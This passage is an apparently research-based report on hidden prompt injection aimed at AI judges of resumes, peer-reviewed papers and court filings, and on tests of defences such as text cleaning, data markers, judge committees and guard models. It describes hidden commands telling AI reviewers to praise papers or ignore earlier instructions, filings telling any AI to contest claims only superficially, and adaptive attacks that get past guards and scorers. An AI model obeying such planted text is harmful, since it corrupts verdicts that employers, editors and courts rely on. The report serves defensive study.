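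*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) tested language models on commands that websites had embedded in their pages. Smaller models followed the commands in up to 8% of cases when they received a page as plain text, and less often when the page kept its structure. Many model judges also receive submissions as plain text, but websites may embed commands for purposes other than changing a verdict, so the 8% figure does not apply directly to resumes or listings.

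### Evasion that nobody detects

Nearly all of these counts include only manipulation that somebody caught. An email that fooled Sublime would look like ordinary mail to the company unless the recipient reported it, so Sublime could easily see no successful attacks even if there were many. Falling counts are ambiguous for the same reason. The decline in hireEZ's rate during 2025 could mean that fewer applicants hid text, or that more of them hid it in ways the detector misses. Applicants may also have moved their claims into visible text, which neither of Zhang and colleagues' detectors would check.

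The overlap between two detectors' findings can give a rough estimate of how many manipulations both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals in one catch and checking what share of a second catch is marked. In the group of resumes that both of Zhang and colleagues' detectors examined, the visual detector found 558 real manipulations, and the cascade detector had caught 517 of them, or 93%. If the cascade detector caught 93% of all the manipulated resumes, its estimated 683 real cases imply a total of about 737. The two detectors together found about 724, so they would have missed about 13.

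The method assumes that the detectors fail independently, which is unlikely here because both rely on GPT-5 to decide whether hidden text is deliberate. If one misclassifies a passage as a conversion error, the other probably will too. The true number of misses is likely higher than 13, but the data do not show by how much.

A larger random check would narrow the range. If reviewers examined 3,000 unflagged resumes and found no hidden text, the operator could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 unflagged resumes contained it. User reports, which were the source of EvoHarmBench's posts, also reveal some failures, but only when a reader notices the problem and reports it. Rejected candidates can't report hidden text in the winning resume because they never see that resume.

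An employer could also submit invented resumes containing known manipulations to a copy of its screening system. This would measure how often the manipulations succeed, which cannot be determined from the hireEZ data, without taking a place from any real applicant.

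## Documented cases in peer review and the courts

In academic publishing and the courts, editors and judges have traced some hidden text to particular people and asked them to explain it. Several said they were testing the system rather than trying to fool it. Counts of hidden text in resumes and emails, by contrast, rarely show who wrote it or why.

### Eighteen preprints

In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that 17 papers on the preprint server arXiv contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers. A preprint is a paper that its authors post online, often while a journal or conference is still reviewing it. Jones (2026) writes in *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers* that 14 institutions were involved. They were in eight countries, according to Superinteressante's *Cientistas ocultam comandos de IA em artigos para obter boas avaliações*, and most of the papers were in computer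 science.

Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched the same server for phrases typical of hidden prompts and found 18 papers with prompts in white or microscopic type. He sorted the prompts into four types.

| What the hidden text asked for | Papers |
|---|---|
| A positive review | 10 |
| A recommendation to accept the paper | 3 |
| Both | 2 |
| A review that follows a detailed outline | 3 |

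The outline listed strengths for the model to praise and trivial weaknesses for it to mention, such as small formatting problems. Superinteressante describes one 186-word hidden passage of this kind. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, specific commands like these had more effect than a general request for praise, but most of the 18 papers contained only general requests.

Seven papers contained the same hidden prompt, word for word. Lin takes such repetition as a sign that authors copied the prompts from each other. Superinteressante traces the practice to a social media post from November 2024, in which a researcher at the chip company Nvidia suggested that a hidden prompt might protect authors from harsh AI reviews. The dates on Lin's list fit this account. Authors first posted 12 of the papers in 2025, and Lin lists revised versions of the six older ones.

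Nobody has shown that a model acted on any of these prompts during a real review. In the *Publish to Perish* pilot, commands like these had almost no effect on GPT-4o. Lin tried some prompts, and they made no difference when he explicitly asked the model for criticism. A reviewer who asked only for "a review" might have had a different result.

One author planned to withdraw a paper, while another defended the practice of hiding a prompt to get a favourable review. In a 2025 statement, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) treated this practice as misconduct. Lin prefers the milder category of "questionable research practice", partly because he cannot establish what each author intended. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) listed guidelines in South Korea that ban hidden prompts.

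### Were the prompts traps for lazy reviewers?

The authors mainly argued that the prompts would expose "lazy reviewers" who let a chatbot do their work. This defence has some basis, because a hidden prompt affects a review only if someone gives the paper to a model, and many journals forbid that. James Heathers, who investigates scientific misconduct, said the authors were trying to turn other people's dishonesty to their own advantage.

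Lin replies that a real trap would not benefit the person who sets it. For example, an author could hide an instruction to review a different paper, which would expose any reviewer who pasted in the result. All the prompts Lin found were instructions that would help the author. He accepts that motives probably varied, from naive copying to deliberate manipulation.

A hidden request for praise is also a poor trap because a glowing review is not clear evidence that the request worked. The reviewer may have liked the paper, or a chatbot may have praised it without being told to, as most of the models in Keuper's experiment did. Even an author who felt sure that a chatbot wrote the review would have to give up a favourable verdict to report it.

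At some journals, a trap for reviewers who use AI would catch people who had broken no rule. Lin cites a study of the top 100 medical journals, which found that 46% prohibited AI in peer review, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance. The defence is strongest at a venue with a clear ban, but such a venue can set its own traps, as two conferences did in 2026.

### A retraction in November 2026

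Lin found no hidden prompts in published, peer-reviewed articles in July 2025. In October 2026, a hidden prompt appeared in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*, a Taylor & Francis journal. The prompt told an AI model to ignore its earlier instructions, review the paper positively and mention nothing negative. Jones reports that Zeynep Arsel, a marketing professor at Concordia University in Montreal, drew attention to it on LinkedIn.

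Taylor & Francis announced on 19 November that it had retracted the article. According to the retraction notice, quoted in Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by journal after investigation*, the prompt was in the data availability statement, where authors normally explain how readers can get their data. The authors confirmed that they had put it in the revised manuscript. The notice cites a breach of the journal's editorial policies as the reason, and the corresponding author agreed to the retraction.

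The published accounts don't show whether any reviewer gave the manuscript to a model. If the authors added the prompt only during revision, it could not have influenced the first round of reviews. The journal also failed to notice the text before publication. Arsel blames reviewers who don't read the papers, publishers who automate steps such as the final copy-edit, and authors who try to game the system.

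Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a separate case. Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden, found a tiny text box inside a figure in a preprint on another server, SSRN. The box contained a request for a review that was balanced but good overall. The journal version of the paper does not contain the box, so a search of published articles would have missed it. Lin had warned that authors could include a prompt during review and remove it before publication. A request for balance may also be harder to detect from the review itself, since a review with a few mild criticisms looks more natural than one with none.

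### The Parauapebas fine

On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, fined two lawyers over hidden text in the petition that opened their client's case. The client, a machine operator, was suing a farm for overtime and other payments. The text, white on a white background, told any AI system to contest the petition only superficially and leave its documents unchallenged. Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, calls the ruling Brazil's first public precedent for punishing prompt injection in a court filing.

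The court's software processed this text but did not follow its instructions. The software is Galileu, a generative AI system that helps judges and staff analyse filings and draft decisions. According to TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem*, Galileu issued an alert and blocked the suspicious content. Tarde's *Advogadas são condenadas e afastadas após uso de IA em ação judicial* reports that the judge made the final decision after a human check.

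The judge ruled that hiding the AI command in the petition was an "act offending the dignity of justice". *Juiz pune advogadas que usaram comando oculto de IA para manipular decisão* (2026) reports that he found no concrete harm to the proceedings but wanted the penalty to teach a lesson. He fined the lawyers 10% of the value of the claim, or about 84,250 reais, though the law allowed up to 20%. He did not punish the client, because only a lawyer can draft such a petition. The court awarded the client part of what he had claimed.

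The state bar association suspended both lawyers for 30 days and referred them to its ethics tribunal, according to O Liberal's *OAB do Pará suspende advogadas que usaram 'código invisível' para enganar IA*. The lawyers said they would appeal, and one said in a separate statement that she had not had access to the case file before the ruling.

In a joint statement, the lawyers denied trying to influence the judge. They said they had aimed the text at the other side's lawyers, who might use AI to write the defence, and wanted to protect their client from AI. The wording gives this account some support, because contesting a petition is the defendant's job. If so, the target was an AI drafting assistant rather than a model acting as a judge. But the text addressed any AI system, and the judge concluded that it could equally have corrupted a draft ruling. He treated both possibilities as misconduct.

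The text did not affect the defence either. Lerer reports in *When Text Became a Weapon* that the defendant never filed a response or came to the hearing.

### More fines in Brazil

Other Brazilian cases followed. In June 2026, a judge in Sousa, in the state of Paraíba, fined a lawyer a total of 32,800 reais after finding hidden AI commands in a petition, according to PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026). An appeal judge refused the lawyer's request for an emergency order suspending the penalty, as PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026) reports.

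A case reached Brazil's Supreme Court in the autumn. Freitas and Ramalho (2026), in *Moraes multa advogado por usar comando oculto de IA em petição*, report that Justice Alexandre de Moraes fined a lawyer for using a hidden AI command in a petition. The lawyer was defending someone charged over the riots of 8 January 2023. A month later, RedeTV!'s *Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF* (2026) described a Supreme Court fine for an instruction in small letters, which may be the same fine.

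Court administrators have also warned judges about hidden prompts. CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), a technical note for judges in the state of Minas Gerais, classifies them as a new form of bad-faith litigation. According to Cardozo and Silva's *Nota Técnica 24/2026* (2026), the state court of Acre adopted the note in July, together with a security protocol against prompt injection.

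### The Connecticut "audit"

On 6 August 2026, a judge in Connecticut cited the Parauapebas ruling when he sanctioned a self-represented plaintiff for hiding a prompt injection in a filing in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a privacy and discrimination case. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, believe this was the first US decision to punish prompt injection aimed at a court. Gizmodo's *Dude Reportedly Hides Prompt Injections in Legal Filing* dates the filing to 26 July.

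A court filing contained instructions, in white 3-point type, for any AI model that read the filing to agree with it. The law firm Alston & Bird points out that the instructions also included approving a motion that the court had already denied. According to Bush and Gray, the judge, Walter Spader Jr., noticed unusual white space while reading the filings on paper.

No model at the court acted on the text, because the court does not use AI to review filings. Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, reports that Spader used Google's Gemini to translate the Brazilian ruling. The accounts of the case don't establish whether the defendant's lawyers ran the filing through a model.

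The plaintiff told the court that he had been auditing it. Some of his motions had come back with only the word "DENIED", and he wanted to know whether anyone had read them. But he kept hiding messages, including a misspelled greeting and a link to a video, after the court ordered him to explain himself. He said these were jokes. Spader did not find his explanation credible.

*Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) quotes an email to the news site 404 Media in which the plaintiff argued that the instruction could have had only two outcomes. If the court had no AI system, nobody would find the text, and if it had one, the audit would confirm that. But a person found the text without any AI. The argument also leaves out the most serious possibility, in which a model follows the instruction and produces a favourable summary that doesn't mention it. The plaintiff would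 then have gained an advantage without learning whether a model had read the filing. An instruction to insert an odd phrase would have been a better test, both here and in the preprints.

Connecticut's new court rules on AI did not cover this conduct, because they require people to verify what an AI tool produces, and the plaintiff had tampered with what such a tool would read. Spader relied instead on the good-faith certification that filers make under sections 4-2(b) and 4-9 of the state's Practice Book, the duty of candour, and the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings. He compared the hidden text to an *ex parte* communication, in which one side contacts the judge without the other side's knowledge.

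The court sanctioned the plaintiff by revoking his permission to file electronically. He now has to bring paper documents to the court in person, but he can continue his case and may still use AI to prepare his filings.

A team that surveyed 194 researchers, reviewers and editors concluded that existing misconduct rules in academic publishing also do not clearly address manipulation aimed at AI. Tomorrow's Publisher summarises the survey in *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026).

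### How ICML caught 506 reviewers

In 2026, ICML hid its own instructions in every submitted paper. The conference had two policies for reviewers. Policy A banned language models completely, and Policy B allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish a review. According to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), ICML assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said either policy was acceptable.

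The trap worked as follows:

1. The organisers compiled a list of 170,000 phrases.
2. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random.
3. They added hidden text to the PDF that told a language model to include both phrases in its review.
4. They searched the submitted reviews for the two phrases assigned to that paper.
5. A person checked every match, to exclude reviewers who had noticed the hidden text and were merely commenting on it.

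Each paper's two phrases are drawn at random from a list that allows about 14 billion pairs. A single phrase might be quite ordinary, but an honest reviewer is very unlikely to use both by accident. Agarwal and colleagues calculate a probability of 0.0001 that the method would wrongly flag even one review among all those under Policy A.

The search found 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews at ICML, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a language model. ICML deleted those reviews. It also removed 51 of the reviewers because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases.

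ICML also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, without further review. These papers were linked to 398 "reciprocal reviewers", people designated on a submission to review other papers in return. In the conference's blog post, Agarwal and colleagues originally gave the number of these reviewers as 506, then corrected it to 398 on 26 March. The other 108 flagged reviewers were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission. Some reviewers must have been linked to more than one rejected paper, since there were more papers than reviewers. Co-authors who had nothing to do with the reviews also had their papers rejected.

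The 795 reviews are probably an undercount. News of the hidden text was public for almost the whole review period, so a reviewer could remove it from the PDF or delete the phrases from the answer. In the organisers' tests, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. At a rate of 80%, the 795 reviews would imply about 1,000 in which a reviewer gave the PDF to a model and pasted in the answer. The 1% figure is a share of all reviews, but only those under Policy A could count as violations, so the violation rate among Policy A reviews was higher.

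These reviews are also the best evidence that hidden text can influence real peer review. Hundreds of reviewers gave a PDF to a model and submitted the result without noticing that the model had followed the hidden instruction. An author's hidden prompt could reach a model in the same way. However, including a stock phrase is a much smaller change than recommending a weak paper, and Torrielli's experiment suggests that whether a model follows a hidden instruction depends on its content.

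### Objections at NeurIPS

NeurIPS adopted a similar method for its December 2026 meeting. It bans reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots because this breaches confidentiality, but it allows them to use chatbots for background research. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports two main objections.

Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, argued that using hidden prompts to trap reviewers presumes bad faith and treats them as suspects. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that would not solve the larger problems of peer review, and said that people blame reviewers too much because reviewers' failures are the easiest to see.

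The trap can also cast suspicion on innocent authors. Auer sometimes converts PDFs into Word documents, which makes some hidden text visible. When he found a prompt in the first paper he was reviewing, he assumed its authors had put it there and rejected the paper. He reversed the rejection after finding a prompt in a second paper and reading an online discussion among other researchers. He thinks other reviewers may have rejected papers for the same reason.

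The NeurIPS committee replied that it was contacting reviewers who noticed the prompts and telling them not to penalise the papers. It would not discuss the method in detail because doing so would make the method less effective. Nihar Shah, the scientific integrity chair of ICML 2026, defended hidden prompts as "viable and feasible" and said that researchers had overwhelmingly supported them. He said people were tired of colleagues who pasted in AI-generated reviews.

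The committee's reply only partly answers Auer. A reviewer who finds a hidden prompt and quietly lowers the paper's score will never hear from the committee, and the authors may never learn why their paper did badly. Telling all reviewers that the conference itself had added hidden text would protect those authors. It would also warn reviewers who break the rules, but ICML caught 506 reviewers even though its method was public, so NeurIPS could probably be more open.

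Atito found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed, and The Transmitter quotes fairly ordinary examples of the phrases, such as "The claims of the paper". If NeurIPS used the same phrases in every paper, it would lose much of the protection that ICML's random pairs gave honest reviewers. The instruction may have been the same in each paper with different phrases, but the committee has not explained this. Lin recommends that journals hide harmless prompts of this kind, because they reveal the use of AI without helping any author.

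### Why the known cases are mostly failures

A hidden prompt is documented only when someone finds it, as with the phishing emails that Sublime caught. The fact that no author or litigant has been proven to succeed with one is therefore weak evidence that the technique fails.

Lin describes the 18 papers he found as a lower bound, since he searched public preprints for phrases he already knew about. He could not have found prompts that had unusual wording, were in confidential submissions or had already been removed by the authors. Dividing 18 by the number of preprints on the server would therefore not give a meaningful rate.

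The number of known cases in each country may depend mostly on how actively courts look for hidden text. Brazil has at least three fines and the United States has one known sanction, but Brazil's labour courts use a system that can flag hidden text, and some Brazilian judges have received official warnings about the practice. In Connecticut, the discovery depended on someone noticing white space on a printed page.

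The cases also contain little evidence about the effects of the manipulation, because courts and publishers did not need it to act. Spader and the Parauapebas judge both punished the attempt while accepting that it had changed nothing, and Taylor & Francis needed only the authors' admission.

Conferences could collect better evidence. ICML and NeurIPS already alter submitted PDFs to add their own text, so they could first scan each file for text hidden by authors and publish how many papers contain it, including rejected ones. AAAI, another AI conference, has begun to give every paper an AI-generated review alongside the human ones, according to Lin. When a paper contains a hidden prompt, AAAI could generate reviews with and without the prompt and compare their criticisms.

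## Tests of technical defences

An operator that finds hidden text in a file can delete it before the model reads the file. Other defences act later, when software builds the prompt, when the model answers or when several models vote. Each defence blocks only some kinds of attack, and few tests include an attacker who adapts to the defence.

### Removing text that people cannot see

ResumeShield, a free tool that Barach released in September 2026, cleans a resume in three steps. First, it drops everything a browser would not display. It then deletes invisible characters and replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets. Finally, it blanks out phrases that match a list of typical commands to an evaluator. A separate step marks the remaining text as data.

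Barach tested the tool on 104 synthetic resumes, 72 of which contained a command. He delivered the command in nine ways, using either known phrasings or paraphrases written to get past his own filter. He counted an attack as successful if the screening program obeyed the command, gave the top verdict, or scored the resume more than 10 points out of 100 higher than the same resume without the command.

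| Defence | Successful attacks, of 72 |
|---|---|
| None | 72 (100%) |
| Blanking out commands only | 44 (61.1%) |
| Dropping undisplayed text only | 24 (33.3%) |
| All three cleaning steps | 12 (16.7%) |
| Marking the resume as data only | 0 |
| Everything together | 0 |

The percentages for cleaning follow from how Barach built the test. Six of the nine delivery methods rely on text that a browser does not display, so removing that text stops 48 of the 72 attacks. Half of the remaining 24 use known phrasings, which the tool blanks out, leaving 12, or 16.7% of the total. A test with more paraphrases would have given a higher figure, so 16.7% does not estimate how often real candidates would succeed.

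The tool's detector, which works separately from the cleaning, flagged 68 of the 72 manipulated resumes. The four it missed all contained a paraphrased command in visible text. Barach calls the attacker's problem a "concealment dilemma". Rewording a command gets it past a list of phrases, but hiding it is itself suspicious, and leaving it visible risks a recruiter reading it. That risk is much smaller for the sentence of general praise in Baxi and colleagues' experiment, which would look like ordinary boasting.

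The detector flagged none of the 32 clean resumes, but its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 9%. The tool does not yet read PDF or Word files, which many applicants send and which allow more ways to hide text, so the test provides little evidence of how well it would work on them.

### Marking the resume as data

ResumeShield's last step puts a marker before and after the resume and tells the model never to follow instructions between the markers. The software first deletes any copies of the markers from the resume, so a candidate cannot close the protected section early.

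No attack succeeded against this step, but Barach did not test it on a language model. His screening program is a simulation that follows commands outside the markers and ignores commands inside them, so the result was certain in advance. He acknowledges that a real model would respect the markers only partially and calls a test on real models the most valuable next step. Ye and colleagues' finding that models infer authorship from style also suggests that a real model would follow some commands inside the markers.

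In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave five recent language models the operator's questions in a system prompt and the submitted message inside tags. Direct commands and self-justifying statements got at most 6% of the blocked requests through when the models screened harmful requests. The experiment had no version without tags, so the result may be due to the models' training rather than the tags.

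Barach concludes that separating text with markers protects better than filtering it, but he tested only commands. Filtering would remove hidden lists of skills, which were far more common than commands in the hireEZ data and which markers would not stop. Together, the two defences take less than a millisecond per document and add about 55 tokens to the prompt, so an employer has little reason not to use both.

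### A signed record for grant applications

Bicakci's design for research funders, published in April 2026, combines cleaning with a record that outsiders can check. It is a proposal without an experiment, so it has no measured benefit or false positive rate. It works as follows:

1. Software computes a hash of the original file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. It extracts the text a person can see and computes a second hash.
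3. It lists anything suspicious in a report, instead of deleting it silently.
4. The model evaluates the cleaned text inside a protected part of the processor, which even the machine's operator cannot read or alter.
5. The system signs a record that links both hashes, the model, the scoring guide and the result.

An auditor could use the record to confirm that the agency used the declared model and scoring guide and that nobody changed the score afterwards. This mainly protects applicants from mistakes or tampering by the agency. Bicakci says the signature does not prove the evaluation was fair or correct. If a hidden command survived the cleaning, the record would authenticate the manipulated score.

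The design would help more with disputes about hidden text, because an appeal board could see what the software found in the file. The software looks for phrases that sound like commands to an evaluator, so a proposal to study prompt injection could trigger a false alarm by quoting them. Listing such phrases in the report would harm an honest applicant less than automatically rejecting the proposal.

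### Detectors for injected text

In the hireEZ test, general-purpose injection detectors either missed most manipulated resumes or flagged nearly all the honest ones. Maloyan's October 2026 doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, compares simpler filters with committees of models that vote on the verdict. The attacker used an automated search that kept revising the injected text.

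| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None (Gemma 3 4B alone) | 73.8% |
| Check for improbable text | 58.4% |
| Filter for commands | 63.7% |
| General content moderation | 67.5% |
| All filters combined | 42.1% |
| Committee of 3 models | 39.4% |
| Committee of 5 models | 26.8% |
| Committee of 7 models | 19.3% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 6 or 7 points, so content moderation may have had no effect, and the combined filters did about as well as the committee of three. The table gives no false positive rates, so it does not show how many honest submissions the filters would block.

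These results are older than the thesis. Maloyan credits the defence table to an earlier article written with Ashinov and Namiot, and the attack rates without defences match those in Maloyan and Namiot's April 2025 study. The models are several generations old, and the starting rate of 73.8% is probably higher than an ordinary submitter could achieve.

Maloyan also reports on a 2024 competition in which people tried to extract a secret from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Three layers of defence (instructions, a program and a second model) reduced the success rate of these attacks from about 90% to 15–25%. Contestants could adapt, and no combination of filters stopped every class of attack. Guarding a secret is a different task from judging a submission, but the result suggests that layered defences reduce the risk of manipulation but don't eliminate it.

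### Fixed questions and fixed answers

Besides limiting what the judge reads, an operator can limit what it decides, for example by giving it a fixed rubric. The newer models in the Wharton grading trials mostly resisted injected commands, but all the trials used a fixed rubric, so the rubric's effect is unknown.

Li and colleagues tested a stricter arrangement using Jev, a commercial judge from TypeSafe AI that generates no text. The operator writes questions in advance, and Jev returns a probability for each permitted answer. Ordinary code then uses these probabilities to pass the submission, block it or send it to a person. A submitter can still try to shift the probabilities.

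The benefit depended on the task. In a test with 100 harmful requests to a chatbot, adding one sentence that changed what the message asked for led Jev to pass 9% of the requests it had blocked. The same sentence led GPT-6 Astra to pass 56% of the requests it had blocked, and GPT-5.6 Sol 54%. Li and colleagues note that passing a message changed in this way is not necessarily a mistake, so the gap may overstate Jev's advantage.

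Jev did worse on phishing emails. Without any attack, it caught 62% of them, compared with 77% to 81% for three GLM models. Text made to look like an earlier moderation verdict, which had never worked on the harmful requests, got 19% to 29% of the flagged emails past Jev. At the higher rate, Jev would catch only 44% of phishing emails.

Li and colleagues suggest that Jev is more robust when the judge can check a clear rule than when it must weigh several clues. For the tea listing, the judge can answer "Does it claim to treat a disease?" by checking a clear rule, but "Is it misleading?" is harder to reduce to a rule.

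Jev also wrongly flagged 27% of harmless requests, compared with 9% to 17% for the language models. The researchers chose harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so the rates would probably be lower for ordinary messages. But some of Jev's resistance to evasion may come from blocking more requests overall.

An adaptive search got 5 of 50 requests past Jev and 11 of 50 past GPT-6 Astra, a difference that could be due to chance. A fast judge is also quicker to attack. Jev answers in 0.7 seconds, so the search ran about eight times faster against it. In another attack, Jev passed seven of the 79 requests it had previously flagged, all with low confidence. A rule that sends low-confidence verdicts to a person would have caught them.

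### Three judges instead of one

Suppose three judges each wrongly pass 30% of manipulated listings, and their errors are independent. Under a majority vote, a manipulated listing passes if exactly two judges pass it (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 18.9%) or all three do (0.3³ = 2.7%), so 21.6% of manipulated listings get through. The voting rule also affects how often honest listings are wrongly blocked.

| Rule | Manipulated listings that pass | Honest listings blocked |
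|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 30% | 5% |
| Majority of three | 21.6% | 0.7% |
| All three must pass the listing | 2.7% | 14.3% |

If the three judges always make the same mistakes, all three rules give 30% and 5%, so the operator gains nothing by paying for two extra judges.

As with repeated runs of one judge, a majority vote among several judges helps only if each is usually right. Maloyan's committee results are puzzling because the adaptive search fooled the five judges in the main tests 58.6% of the time on average, and independent judges with error rates that high should do worse as a committee than individually.

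The attack may have been tuned to only one committee member. Suppose it fools that member 73.8% of the time and each of the others 30% of the time, independently. It would then succeed against committees of three, five and seven 40%, 28% and 21% of the time, close to the reported 39.4%, 26.8% and 19.3%. The 30% is an assumption, but text developed on open models worked on commercial ones at a similar rate in the April 2025 study. To explain the results, Maloyan also hypothesises that attacks carry over only partially between different models.

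If it is correct, the committees protect against a submitter who practised on one model. A submitter who can see the committee's verdicts could instead search for text that fools most of its members. The comparison also uses the most vulnerable judge, Gemma 3 4B, as its baseline. Replacing that judge with Claude 3 Opus alone would have lowered the rate to 42.9%, about the same as with the committee of three, using one model call per submission instead of three.

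### How often judges make the same mistakes

Two studies measure how far judges' errors overlap. Both convert the overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges count as ten independent judges when ρ = 0, but as only one when ρ = 1.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the figure above about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected from independent judges with the same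 individual error rates. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable interpretations, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed and counted a model as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. However, on a different task, choosing the better of two answers, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.0 independent judges.

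Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) used that second kind of task and newer models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. The table covers 400 pairs of answers.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
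| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models come from different companies, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. On a separate set of 300 pairs about safety, their majority vote scored 68.0%, below their individual average of 71%. Adding small models to a group of leading ones made the errors more independent. The mixed group scored highest on the safety pairs, at 71.3%, but not on the pairs in the table.

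In a simple model of this correlation, the tea marketplace's three judges give one shared verdict 56% of the time and vote independently otherwise. The majority then wrongly passes 26.3% of manipulated listings, so using three judges lowers the 30% rate by less than 4 points.

Neither study used manipulated submissions, where the overlap could be larger because the submitter is looking for weaknesses. In EvoHarmBench, rewrites developed against one moderator were about 70% as successful against another. This result is a better guide for a marketplace than the sentence and answer tests, and it suggests that a committee of leading models would give limited protection against disguised wording.

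### Guard models for other AI systems

A guard model is a model judge that checks messages to or from a chatbot, so the submitter is often the chatbot's user. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The best model overall, Qwen3Guard 8B, was right on 91.0% of the public prompts but 33.8% of the new ones.

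The two sets are hard to compare because the public one contains about 500 harmless prompts and the new one only 10. A guard that passes nearly everything scores well on harmless prompts and so appears to do much better on the public set. The last two columns of the table are estimates for harmful prompts only, calculated from Young's published rates. They are ranges because a guard could have judged all ten harmless new prompts correctly or all ten wrongly.

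| Guard model | Accuracy, public set | Accuracy, new set | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–45% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard and WildGuard missed far more of the new attacks than of the old ones. Llama Guard missed most of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its apparent drop of 26 points was not a real decline. Young's conclusion that every model got substantially worse on new attacks is therefore too strong.

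Young suspects that some models had trained on the public prompts, but he accepts that the test cannot prove it. Unlike the public prompts, the new ones placed harmful requests in plausible professional settings, so they may simply be harder. All the prompts were fixed in advance, so an adaptive attacker might do better. The three most accurate guards wrongly blocked 8% to 12% of harmless prompts.

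Two of the guards answered the user's request instead of classifying it, in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses. The software around a guard should therefore block a message or send it to a person when the guard returns no usable verdict.

Specialised training did not reliably protect guards from manipulation in Li and colleagues' phishing test either. Adding one short statement to the emails made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of those it had flagged without it. But in their test of injection detection, the same statement made Prompt Guard 2, another guard from Meta, flag more injections.

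### When the scorer is wrong

To measure how well a guard protects a chatbot, researchers have to decide which of the chatbot's responses are harmful. They usually leave this to another model. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four such scorers on 596 responses that people had already labelled, 45% of them as harmful. The attack success rate that each scorer would report follows from its precision and recall:

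reported rate = true rate × recall / precision

| Scorer | Precision | Recall | Reported attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

A research team could report from the same chatbot responses that almost every attack had failed if it used the smallest Qwen model, or that most had worked if it used the classifier.

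Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the scorer's precision. This works for the classifier here, giving 44%, because the classifier misses very few harmful responses. It does not correct the rates from the scorers that miss most harmful responses. It also fails when a defence changes the share of responses that are harmful, because precision depends on that share.

For example, the classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless responses. If a perfect defence stopped every attack and this error rate stayed the same, the classifier would still report a success rate of 16%, and multiplying by the old precision would leave 13%. A more general correction uses the recall r and the false positive rate f:

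true rate = (reported rate − f) / (r − f)

This gives 0% for the perfect defence and 45% for Gao's original sample. It is valid only if r and f stay constant, and they may not. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares scorers with human labels, and according to Gao, the scorers become less accurate when the attack, the chatbot or the data changes. A team that compares two defences may therefore need new human labels for each one.

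The scorers were also easy to mislead. Gao put harmless-looking text around harmful text, which was left unchanged. For each of the three general language models, at least one such addition reversed the verdict on 57% to 100% of the responses the model had correctly flagged. For the classifier, the figure was only 3.4%, but an automated search with access to its parameters reversed 21 of 30 verdicts. People checked 80 of the reversed cases, and all still contained the harmful content.

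A defence could appear to work because it changed the style of the chatbot's answers. If it made the chatbot apologise first and then comply, some scorers would record a refusal. Gao used small open models as scorers and did not tune their instructions, so larger scorers may be more reliable, but researchers who use one still need to check it.

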